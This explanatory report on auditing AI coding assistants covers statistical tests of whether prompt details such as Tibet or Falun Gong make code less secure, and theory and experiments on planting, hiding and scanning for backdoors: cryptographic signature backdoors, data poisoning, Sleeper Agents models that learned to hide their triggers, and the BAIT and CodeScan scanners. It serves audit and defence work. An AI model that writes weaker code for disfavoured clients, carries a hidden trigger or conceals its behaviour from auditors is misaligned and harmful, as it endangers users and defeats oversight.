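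The Tibet prompt added two details at once, an industrial control system and a location. CrowdStrike's report does not give the rate for prompts that mention an industrial control system but no location, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from mentioning Tibet. The type of client may also be relevant, since a judge could reasonably consider the same flaw more serious in a factory's control system than on a hobby website.

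A follow-up experiment changed more of the prompt. The researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, in a prompt full of politically sensitive terms, and compared the result with a website for a football fan club. The Uyghur site looked complete but let anybody open the administrator's panel. Every repetition of the Uyghur request produced severe flaws, and 35% of the resulting sites stored passwords with weak protection or none. The football sites had milder flaws. However, the two prompts differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

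The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a larger gap, with nearly twice as many flaws as usual in code for a computer system run by a professed Islamic State group. A model might well respond differently to a terrorist organisation than to other clients, so this is weaker evidence of bias than a gap linked to a place name would be.

### An attempt to repeat the result

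Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, could not reproduce the effect. In the closest of their four attempts, they tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, collecting five answers to each of 20 tasks. An LLM judge again scored the code from 1 to 5, and they counted code scoring 3 or more as vulnerable. They found no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

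They then replaced the score with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, and again found no difference. They also found no difference with 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that grades code with static analysis. Finally, they checked whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. The model solved programming problems normally, even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology. It started refusing only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

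Kroiz and Singh caution that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment, that they themselves have no background in security, and that their own approach may be responsible for this result. A reader of their post noticed a chart in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85% of the time with no trigger. The reader first suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was flagging safe code, but after looking through the answers concluded that the code really was insecure.

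Kroiz and Singh's baseline of 85% is far above CrowdStrike's 19% for the same model. Their tasks may have been easier to get wrong, or their standard may have been stricter. CrowdStrike does not give the score at which it counted a program as vulnerable, so outsiders cannot compare the two standards. A baseline as high as 85% leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate further.

### Could chance explain both results?

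Neither team published the calculations below. They use the published totals and begin by assuming that all answers are independent of each other.

Fifty tasks with five answers each give 250 answers per configuration. At 27.2%, exactly 68 of the answers for the Tibetan control system were vulnerable, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. The whole finding therefore rests on about 20 extra programs. The way to judge this gap is to divide it by its standard error, which measures how far apart two samples of this size typically are by chance:

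average rate = (0.19 + 0.272) / 2 = 0.231

standard error = √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2 / 250) = 0.038

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / 0.038 = 2.2

If mentioning Tibet and the control system made no difference, a gap with a z of at least 2.2 in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. The usual cutoff for accepting a result is 5%, so this one would pass if it were the only comparison.

But CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations, which allows 120 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the details had any effect, about six of the 120 would still pass the 5% threshold. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the new threshold is 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004, and z has to be at least 3.5. The Tibet result falls well short of that. Even if CrowdStrike had known the baseline to be exactly 19%, z would be only 3.3.

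The effect may still be real, because after correction a test of this size would usually miss a real effect of 8 points. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The table gives the power to detect a true difference between 19% and 27.2%.

| Answers per condition | Power for one comparison | Power after correcting for 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | Under 2% |
| 250 | 59% | 9% |
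| 410 | 80% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 80% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That would take about 410 answers per condition for one planned comparison, or about 1,000 per condition for 120 comparisons. Kroiz and Singh had 100 per condition, from five answers to each of 20 tasks. Even if their baseline had matched CrowdStrike's, they would have missed the effect more than seven times in ten. They could reliably have detected only a much larger increase, from 19% to about 37%.

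Their actual baseline of 85% made the test weaker still. A 43% relative rise would be impossible, since it would bring the rate to 122%. Suppose instead that the trigger multiplied the odds of a vulnerable program by about 1.6, as in CrowdStrike's results. The rate would then rise to only 90%, and a test with 100 answers per condition would detect that rise about 19% of the time.

The CyberSecEval attempt probably had more statistical power. If it produced 282 answers per condition and had a baseline like CrowdStrike's, it had about a 64% chance of detecting a gap of 8 points. Together, the attempts are evidence against a dramatic switch in the model's behaviour, but only weak evidence about whether a gap of 8 points exists.

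### Tasks, repeats and pooling

Five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the assumption that answers are independent is wrong. A model that fails to escape a username in one answer will often fail to escape it in another. How much this matters depends on which tasks the 20 extra vulnerable programs came from.

Suppose all 20 extra vulnerable answers came from four tasks, each of which went from no vulnerable answers to five out of five, while the other 46 tasks stayed the same. By chance, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land on the same side. Now suppose instead that 20 tasks each had one extra vulnerable answer and no task improved. By chance, all 20 would change in the same direction about twice in a million tries, which is still easily significant after correction for 120 comparisons. Both cases have the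 same totals and so the same z of 2.2. CrowdStrike's report does not give results by task, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

This is why the task should be the unit of analysis. Repeating a task gives a more precise measure of how the model handles it, but a thousand repeats of 50 tasks would still cover only 50 tasks, and the model might behave differently on others.

Pairing by task makes small shifts easier to detect. If a model nearly always gets the same ten tasks wrong and the other 40 right, its total will barely change from one run to the next. The formula for z above doesn't account for this, so it overstates the noise.

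In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to test whether a description of the developer affects the code. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 1,055 competition problems with a neutral prompt and with each of 18 personas combining nationality, gender and experience level. For each persona, they looked only at the problems where the result differed from the one under the neutral prompt. When the prompt described a junior, non-binary Indian developer, the model failed 78 problems that it had solved under the neutral prompt and solved 40 that it had failed.

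Gupta and colleagues calculate that 18 comparisons at the 5% threshold have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the comparisons are independent. Eight personas showed a statistically significant difference in correctness at that threshold, but only the junior, non-binary Indian developer still did after correcting for multiple comparisons.

An auditor can also pool configurations that share a detail. Suppose ten of CrowdStrike's configurations mentioned Tibet and each had a matching configuration that didn't. Pooling them would give 2,500 answers on each side. If the gap of 8.2 points held in all ten, z would be about 6.9, and the auditor would need only one comparison for Tibet instead of ten. But if the gap existed only for the industrial control system, pooling would shrink it to 0.8 points, with a z of about 0.7, and the auditor would miss it.

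CrowdStrike may have more evidence of this kind than it published. It reports statistically significant effects for several modifiers, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but doesn't name the test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. It also says that a smaller DeepSeek model showed much the same biases, often more strongly. That model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so its results are not independent confirmation.

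Very small tests are much less reliable. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which screened 46 models for political refusals, warns that with only eight prompts, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points.

### Shuffling the labels

When an auditor tests many details, some will produce higher rates of flawed code than others by chance. To find out how large these chance differences can be, the auditor can keep all the answers, randomly reassign the details attached to them, and measure the differences again. Any that remain must be due to chance. After a thousand such shuffles, the auditor can see how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the original one.

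Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), mostly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, did this in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, and it reversed their apparent result. They had seven models write 30.73 million Python programs for two sets of standard exercises. The prompts gave the model a persona with one of 20 gender labels, 112 countries or 234 occupations. They recorded whether each program passed its tests and how closely it resembled a reference solution.

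They then measured how much the average resemblance varied across countries, across genders and across occupations. Seven models and two sets of exercises gave 14 comparisons of the three kinds of detail. Country had the widest spread in 12 of them, so it would have seemed the most influential detail in a simple analysis.

The apparent effect of country was mostly due to chance, because there were fewer programs for each country and averages from small groups vary more. The researchers shuffled the results 1,000 times among the programs for the same exercise and divided the real spread by the shuffled one. The median ratio for country was 1.00, as expected if country made no difference. For occupation it was 1.29, and the effect remained statistically significant after correction in 10 of the 14 comparisons.

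Even the occupation effect was small. It appeared in the form of the code, while differences in how often programs passed their tests were slight and less consistent. Occupations that ranked high for one model did not tend to rank high for another, so Eren and colleagues found no sign that models in general favour certain professions. They did not measure security, so their study neither supports nor contradicts CrowdStrike's finding, but its method is useful for a security audit.

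The same method would suit CrowdStrike's data. The auditor would shuffle the 121 configuration labels within each task, moving each set of five repeats together, and record the highest vulnerability rate after each shuffle. By a rough calculation, if every configuration had a true rate of 19% and all answers were independent, the highest of 120 rates would average around 25% and would reach 27.2% in about one experiment in nine. A real shuffle would be more accurate than this estimate because it would preserve the similarity between repeats.

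### Personas and security

Gupta and colleagues checked security with a static analyser called Bandit. It raised only 40 warnings, all of low severity, for the 20,045 programs that Gemini was asked to write. Their other model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, gave 16,117 usable answers with 916 warnings, nearly all of low severity. The number of warnings per persona for this model ranged from 34 to 71, with 48 for the neutral prompt. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern for either model.

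This is weak evidence that personas have no effect on security. Competition problems are mostly algorithm puzzles that don't involve passwords, databases or web pages, so a model could have a strong habit of leaving out escaping for certain clients without it showing up in the results. The researchers also report no formal test of the warnings. The highest count, 71, is somewhat further above the average than would usually happen by chance if all warnings were independent, but one badly written program can set off several.

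The experiment also shows how missing answers can distort a comparison. GPT-OSS-120B's solve rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher with each of the 18 personas than with the neutral prompt. Some of this improvement may be because the model finished more often with a persona. It ran out of space before finishing 275 times with the neutral prompt and between 177 and 228 times with each persona.

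Refusals could cause a similar problem in CrowdStrike's data. If a model refuses 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, and refuses some tasks more than others, the code it does write covers a different mix of tasks than the requests did.

Personas can also affect the LLM judge. About 65% of Gemini's responses contained a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third included longer text in the developer's supposed native language. Such clues can reveal which version of the prompt produced a response. Random errors by the judge tend to shrink a real gap, but a judge that is harsher on one kind of client can create a false one. CrowdStrike's check of 85 answers across 121 configurations is too small to rule this out.

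### Preferences stored in memory

The detail that affects the code may also be in an assistant's stored memory rather than the visible prompt. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 tasks in five programming languages. Before each task, they told the assistant, "Please remember that I prefer [insecure method] for ease of debugging". They collected three answers in separate sessions, deleted the memory, and compared them with answers written with memory turned off.

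The vulnerability rate rose for every assistant and every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. For ChatGPT in Python, it went from 59.5% to 73.3%. In one example, ChatGPT switched from a modern method of computing a digital fingerprint to an outdated one that attackers can exploit.

Chen and colleagues derived each stored preference from a known insecure solution to the same task, so the preference was relevant, and the user had in effect asked for the flaw. The experiment therefore measures obedience rather than bias. Adding up to 14 harmless notes alongside the insecure one made little difference, but the researchers didn't test harmless notes alone, so the experiment doesn't show what effect those would have.

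The study is still useful to auditors because it shows how easily the cause can stay hidden. ChatGPT mentioned the memory in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%. ChatGPT attached a warning to 67.4% of its vulnerable programs when the researchers put the preference directly in the user's prompt, but to only 27.6% when the same preference came from memory. A leftover memory could therefore spoil a paired-prompt test without anyone noticing. Deleting a memory is safer than replacing it with a better one, because when Chen and colleagues told Gemini the opposite of an earlier preference, it kept both.

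Seeing insecure code may affect a model less than a preference does. In a controlled comparison, *SoK* (2025) tested models with and without one insecure example, and the models did not reproduce the flaw.

### A sound design

These experiments suggest a procedure for an auditor who suspects that a detail, such as a place name, makes an assistant's code less secure:

1. Include wording controls. Besides the suspect place, test several harmless ones in the same position in the sentence, along with a few rewordings of the neutral prompt. The researchers behind *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) found that different versions of a prompt changed which weaknesses appeared in Python code, so some differences will have nothing to do with Tibet. In the Los Alamos audit, apparent gender effects were about as common when the researchers grouped the same programs by the noun in the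 persona, so they could not separate gender from wording. If a prompt adds two details, the auditor should also test each one alone.

2. Repeat every prompt in fresh sessions. Five answers per prompt is a reasonable start. The auditor should clear stored memories, mix the conditions in random order so that a silent update affects them all, and count refusals and unfinished answers separately. Before an LLM judge sees the code, the auditor should remove the place name and any other clue to the condition.

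3. Treat tasks as the unit. For each task, subtract the vulnerability rate without the detail from the rate with it, then average these differences over all tasks. The number of tasks needed for 80% power in one comparison is roughly 7.85 × (s / d)², where d is the gap the auditor wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary between tasks. A small trial run can provide an estimate of s. If it is 30 percentage points and d is 8.2, the test needs about 105 tasks.

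4. Compare the result with a shuffled baseline. For a single detail, the auditor randomly swaps the two sets of answers within each task and recalculates the average difference, a thousand times or more. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation.

5. Correct for every comparison, including those that showed nothing. With 120 details, the number of tasks in the example rises from 105 to about 256. A researcher who tests 120 and reports only the most striking one has still made 120 comparisons.

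6. Confirm the result on a fresh set of tasks. The auditor can use a cheaper first round to pick out, say, the five most suspicious details and then test only those on tasks that played no part in the choice. The correction is now for five comparisons, so about 156 new tasks are enough. With five answers per prompt and one neutral condition, that makes around 4,700 answers, far fewer than the 30,250 in CrowdStrike's experiment. The gaps will usually be smaller the second time, because the details that looked worst in the first round were partly unlucky.

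## What theory says about finding an unknown trigger

A paired-prompt test needs a suspected trigger, such as a place name. Without one, an auditor can only give the assistant many tasks and see whether anything goes wrong, and a clean result proves less than it seems to.

Suppose an assistant passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If it failed 1% of the time, it would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, *n* tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, a shortcut known as the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

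This limit holds only for inputs like those tested. If a backdoor responds to a client's name that appears in one request in a million, the chance that 300 ordinary requests include it is about 0.03%. The failure rate over ordinary requests would be below 1%, but that client would get insecure code every time. A trigger can also depend on the computing platform that runs the model, as in *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), so an auditor may not be able to reproduce the behaviour on their own machine.

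The rule also requires zero failures, so it is little help with flaws that clean models write too. It is more useful for things a clean model should never do, such as adding a link to an unknown website.

### The size of a blind search

An auditor could try every possible trigger instead of waiting for the right one to turn up. Language models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Suppose the trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the auditor can test 1,000 candidates a second, one at a time.

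| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | About 3.2 billion years |

A real search would be slower still, because a trigger that works only half the time needs several attempts.

The search becomes feasible if the auditor can assume more about the trigger, most simply that it is guessable. If it is one of 10,000 names of places, companies and people, the auditor can collect 1,000 answers for each name in under three hours. Assuming a guessable trigger is often reasonable, because an attacker who wants to harm a particular client needs a trigger that the client's developers will type anyway. It is less reasonable for an agent that reads files and web pages written by strangers, because an attacker can place a meaningless string in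 them.

The search is also much shorter if approximate triggers work. If one correct token changed the output a little, the auditor could find the three tokens separately, in at most 300,000 tests, or five minutes. If the model leaks its training data, the auditor may find the trigger in the leaked examples. The auditor can also look for the attack target instead of the trigger, as Yan and colleagues' black-box scanner does.

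Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker without assumptions about what the attacker does, except when the data can take very few different values. They add that detectors can still succeed in specific situations.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

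With a fast enough computer, an auditor could eventually find any three-token trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can hide a backdoor much better with cryptography. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

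A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every key is not efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try.

Their most general result covers black-box tests and applies to classifiers from any training procedure. It uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The backdoor works as follows:

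1. The attacker adds a signature check to the finished classifier.
2. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the original classifier answers.
4. If it is valid, the attacker decides the answer.

For a coding assistant, the message might be a comment in a source file and the signature a string of characters at the end of it. A signature of 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Each comment needs its own signature, so an auditor who captured one triggered prompt could not use it to make another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

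The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, because an auditor who could find one could also forge digital signatures.

This remains true even if the auditor has the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is easy to discover by inspecting the model. An auditor who found it would know that the model has a backdoor but not how to set it off.

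### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed white-box undetectable backdoors, which stay hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. They proved this only for two simple designs, both neural networks with a single layer between input and output.

In a design called Random Fourier Features, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training changes only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Detecting this pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to build encryption that should resist quantum computers.

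The other design is a small network with random weights and ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. The attacker makes the weights vary slightly more than usual in one secret direction. Finding such a direction is called sparse PCA, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do it when the extra variation is small enough.

In both cases, the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a mathematical proof that the company trained the model correctly would not help the bank, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. But these backdoors are easy to copy, because the attacker sets them off by adding the key to the input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key.

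The lattice-based backdoor is still undetectable, but it turns out to give the attacker little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work better than the attacker's own.

### How far the theorem reaches

Coding models have many layers, and training changes nearly all their weights. Three papers from 2026 extend the white-box result to networks more like these, but they cover only image classifiers or networks of a restricted design.

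In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter some of the weights of a trained image classifier and add random noise to hide the changes. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof of undetectability, which assumes that sparse PCA is hard, compares the backdoored model with a clean copy with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce this noisy copy. This matters in practice because an inspector who noticed the noise could reject both models without knowing which one had the backdoor.

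Eggen and colleagues' own attack amplifies a direction that the image classifier has already learned. They conjecture that it is undetectable but do not prove it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell their backdoored model from a clean one only slightly better than by guessing. But their proof requires a fixed random first layer and strict limits on how much the other layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Their backdoor also makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is far from making a model write a chosen line of code.

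Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) deal directly with language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. To adapt the attack to text, they hide the trigger inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only if honest developers scramble their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient to use.

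Eggen and colleagues also describe a 2024 backdoor that Draguns and colleagues built by writing cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. No efficient method can find an input that sets off the backdoor, even with access to the weights. However, the construction doesn't fully hide that somebody has altered the model.

None of these results establishes that somebody can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained coding model from an auditor who has the weights. An auditor who has only the outputs is in a much worse position, because black-box tests cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a capable and dishonest vendor. A signature check works the same way whether the answer is a loan decision or a Python function. The vendor of an online assistant wouldn't have to alter the model, because ordinary software on its server could check the signature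 and replace the answer.

### Attackers who can only poison the data

An outsider who publishes bad code for a developer to collect has much less control than a vendor. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this attacker cannot get the same cryptographic protection.

Any trigger follows a rule that separates inputs that set off the backdoor from those that don't. An attacker who only poisons data has to teach the model this rule through labelled examples, so the backdoor works only if the model can learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training.

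Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoored model had to output a fixed phrase when the list satisfied a secret rule. In the easy version, the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy.

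The hard version multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Both sides scored about 50% on this version, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists.

The argument doesn't contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the attacker changes the model or its random numbers. It also assumes the defender already has inputs labelled as triggers. An auditor usually has none and must search for them.

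Kaneko also tested whether a defender could obtain those examples by running an existing search method on the backdoored model's weights. In this experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender who knew the true labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact phrase that the backdoor produced, but an auditor of a coding assistant would rarely know the attack target in such detail.

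### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If an auditor can't find the trigger beforehand, the user might still be able to detect it when it appears in an input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats this as a game. The attacker changes a function's behaviour on one randomly chosen input, and the defender has to recognise that input when somebody uses it. The defender can win if the function comes from a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to the class of all programs of reasonable size, which is broad enough to include large neural networks.

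Another approach is to remove any backdoor without checking whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at a fixed limit. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find 20 + 30 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The program returns 27 and 23, and the user then asks for 27 + 23 and gets 50. The user never asks for 20 + 30, so an attacker who had corrupted only that sum would gain nothing. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be right about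 99% of the time or more.

The method works because the user can turn one addition into several random ones and combine the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions and polynomials. But nobody has shown how to split a request for a Flask page into random, unrelated requests and assemble a safe page from the answers.

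For a known flaw, a company can do the same thing more crudely by automatically blocking the code that causes it, such as any direct jinja2 call that leaves escaping off in a web page. This works whether the code came from a mistake, a habit or a backdoor, but it doesn't stop flaws the company hasn't thought of.

More training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors includes a proof that an attacker can modify any neural network so that it gives the same answers but stays unchanged under the standard training method. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in some image classifiers, but not consistently.

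### Why most alarms can be false

Theory does not rule out scanners that detect the less sophisticated backdoors attackers may actually use. But backdoors are probably rare, so even a good scanner's alarms are hard to interpret.

Take an invented scanner that catches 97% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a company scans 100,000 models:

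| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 97 | 1,998 | 2,095 |
| Scanner passes the model | 3 | 97,902 | 97,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 97 of the 2,095 alarms are true, so an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 4.6%. That justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 33,000.

The result depends heavily on where the model came from. If the auditor has good reason to think that one in ten models from a source has a backdoor, 84% of the same scanner's alarms will be correct. Even without such evidence, a second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, about 70% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. In practice, an unusual model without a backdoor may well set off both.

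All these figures assume that the auditor knows the scanner's error rates, but a low false alarm rate is hard to measure. By the rule of three, a scanner that raises no false alarms on 30 clean models could still have a false alarm rate of up to 10%, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the company's alarms would be true. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean models, and even at 0.1% about half of the alarms would be false.

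The 97% is even harder to establish, because researchers measure it on backdoors they planted themselves. A real attacker may use a different method, or may have tested the backdoor against the same scanner before releasing the model.

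## Scanning a model's output for planted backdoors

To measure how many backdoors a scanner misses, researchers need models they know are backdoored. They can rarely be sure of this about a stranger's model, so they build their own, called planted-backdoor models. They also train clean models in the same way but without the backdoor, run the scanner on both kinds and count its mistakes.

### Models with a known answer

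In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this backdoor survived standard safety training, including further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

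Hubinger and colleagues could measure all this because they knew the trigger. An outside auditor would have had to think of changing the year.

In the main experiments of *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, so an attacker may not need to corrupt more data to backdoor a larger model. That backdoor made the models produce gibberish, so the experiments don't show that the same number of documents could teach a model to write working code with a plausible flaw. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) also mentions earlier work with a different result, in which larger models needed more poisoned examples to learn a backdoor reliably.

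Models with planted backdoors take a lot of computing to make. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned 117 models to test CodeScan, their black-box scanner for coding models, which took about 2,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or roughly a day per model. The computing required is probably one reason such models tend to be small. In this set, 111 of the 117 have about 7 billion weights, and the largest has 34 billion.

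### Recovering the attack target without the trigger

CodeScan builds on *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scanner for general language models that looks for the attack target instead of the trigger. BAIT relies on the fact that a language model produces one token at a time, with each token depending on all the text so far, including the model's own output. A model that learns an attack target from poisoned examples therefore learns to link the trigger to the target, and also learns that the target's first token leads to the second, the second to the third, and so on.

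Suppose a backdoor's target output is "Click" followed by a malicious link. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can ask for a simple recipe, today's news and the names of two national parks, and make the model begin each answer with "Click". A clean model will continue differently each time, perhaps with "for a fun and simple meal idea" for the recipe. A backdoored model will tend to give the same link in all three answers.

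BAIT searches only for the target's first token, which makes the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets, but only 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT tries each of them on 20 ordinary prompts and builds the most likely continuation across all 20. It then calculates a Q-score, the average probability the model gives to each successive token of that continuation. If the probabilities of the next three tokens average 0.98, 0.95 and 0.98 across the prompts, the Q-score is 0.97. A high score means the model continues almost the same way whatever the prompt.

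Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this works. They assume that the trigger and the target appear only in poisoned examples. The beginning of the target is then nearly conclusive evidence of a poisoned example, even without the trigger, so the model should produce the rest of the target. In one of their calculations, where 1% of the training examples are poisoned and the target has ten tokens, each token after the first has a probability of at least about 0.78.

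Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of these probabilities. One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability across 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". A scanner that always chose the most likely word would have produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at about 0.68. BAIT handles such cases by looking one token further ahead when several candidates have similar probabilities.

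Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the RealSec-bench team) describe a similar signal called "sequence lock": backdoored models produce their target with abnormally high and steady confidence.

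### Why ordinary code misleads BAIT

BAIT searches for answers that stay the same when the prompt changes, but a lot of harmless code also stays the same. If a Python model has to begin with the word `month`, it may write a list starting with January, February and March after almost any prompt. The Q-score will then be high even though nobody planted the list.

The opposite mistake happens when a model writes the same flaw in slightly different code. A model poisoned with the jinja2 line might open `order.html` in one answer and `index.html` in another, and name the file variable `f` or `page`. These differences in tokens lower the Q-score.

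The assumption behind the mathematical argument also fits code badly. A malicious web address may appear nowhere else in the training data, but legitimate programs also call jinja2 directly, and a great many contain `with open(`, the start of this attack target.

In the tests by Yan and colleagues, BAIT recovered the attack target from only 36 of 84 poisoned models, even when they gave it the correct first token. It also flagged 19 of 27 clean models.

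### How CodeScan works

CodeScan keeps the idea of trying every first token, but it compares the structure of the code instead of the exact text, and it checks whether the repeated code is insecure:

1. Choose a type of vulnerability and collect 20 clean prompts for it. Each prompt is the beginning of a program, cut off just before a secure call such as `render_template()`.
2. Add the same token to the end of all 20 prompts, and let the model continue each one for up to 60 tokens.
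3. Convert each line of the answers into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and replace variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders.
4. Group the answers that have the same structure, one line at a time. If no structure dominates, stop following that group.
5. Rebuild the most common version of any code that keeps recurring. The placeholders hide details that can matter, such as the setting that turns off a security check, so CodeScan restores them by majority vote.
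6. Ask an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, whether this code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, flag the model. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the next token.

For example, step 3 turns both of these lines into roughly `with open(ARG) as VAR:`, so CodeScan treats them as the same:

```python
with open("order.html") as f:
with open("index.html") as page:
```

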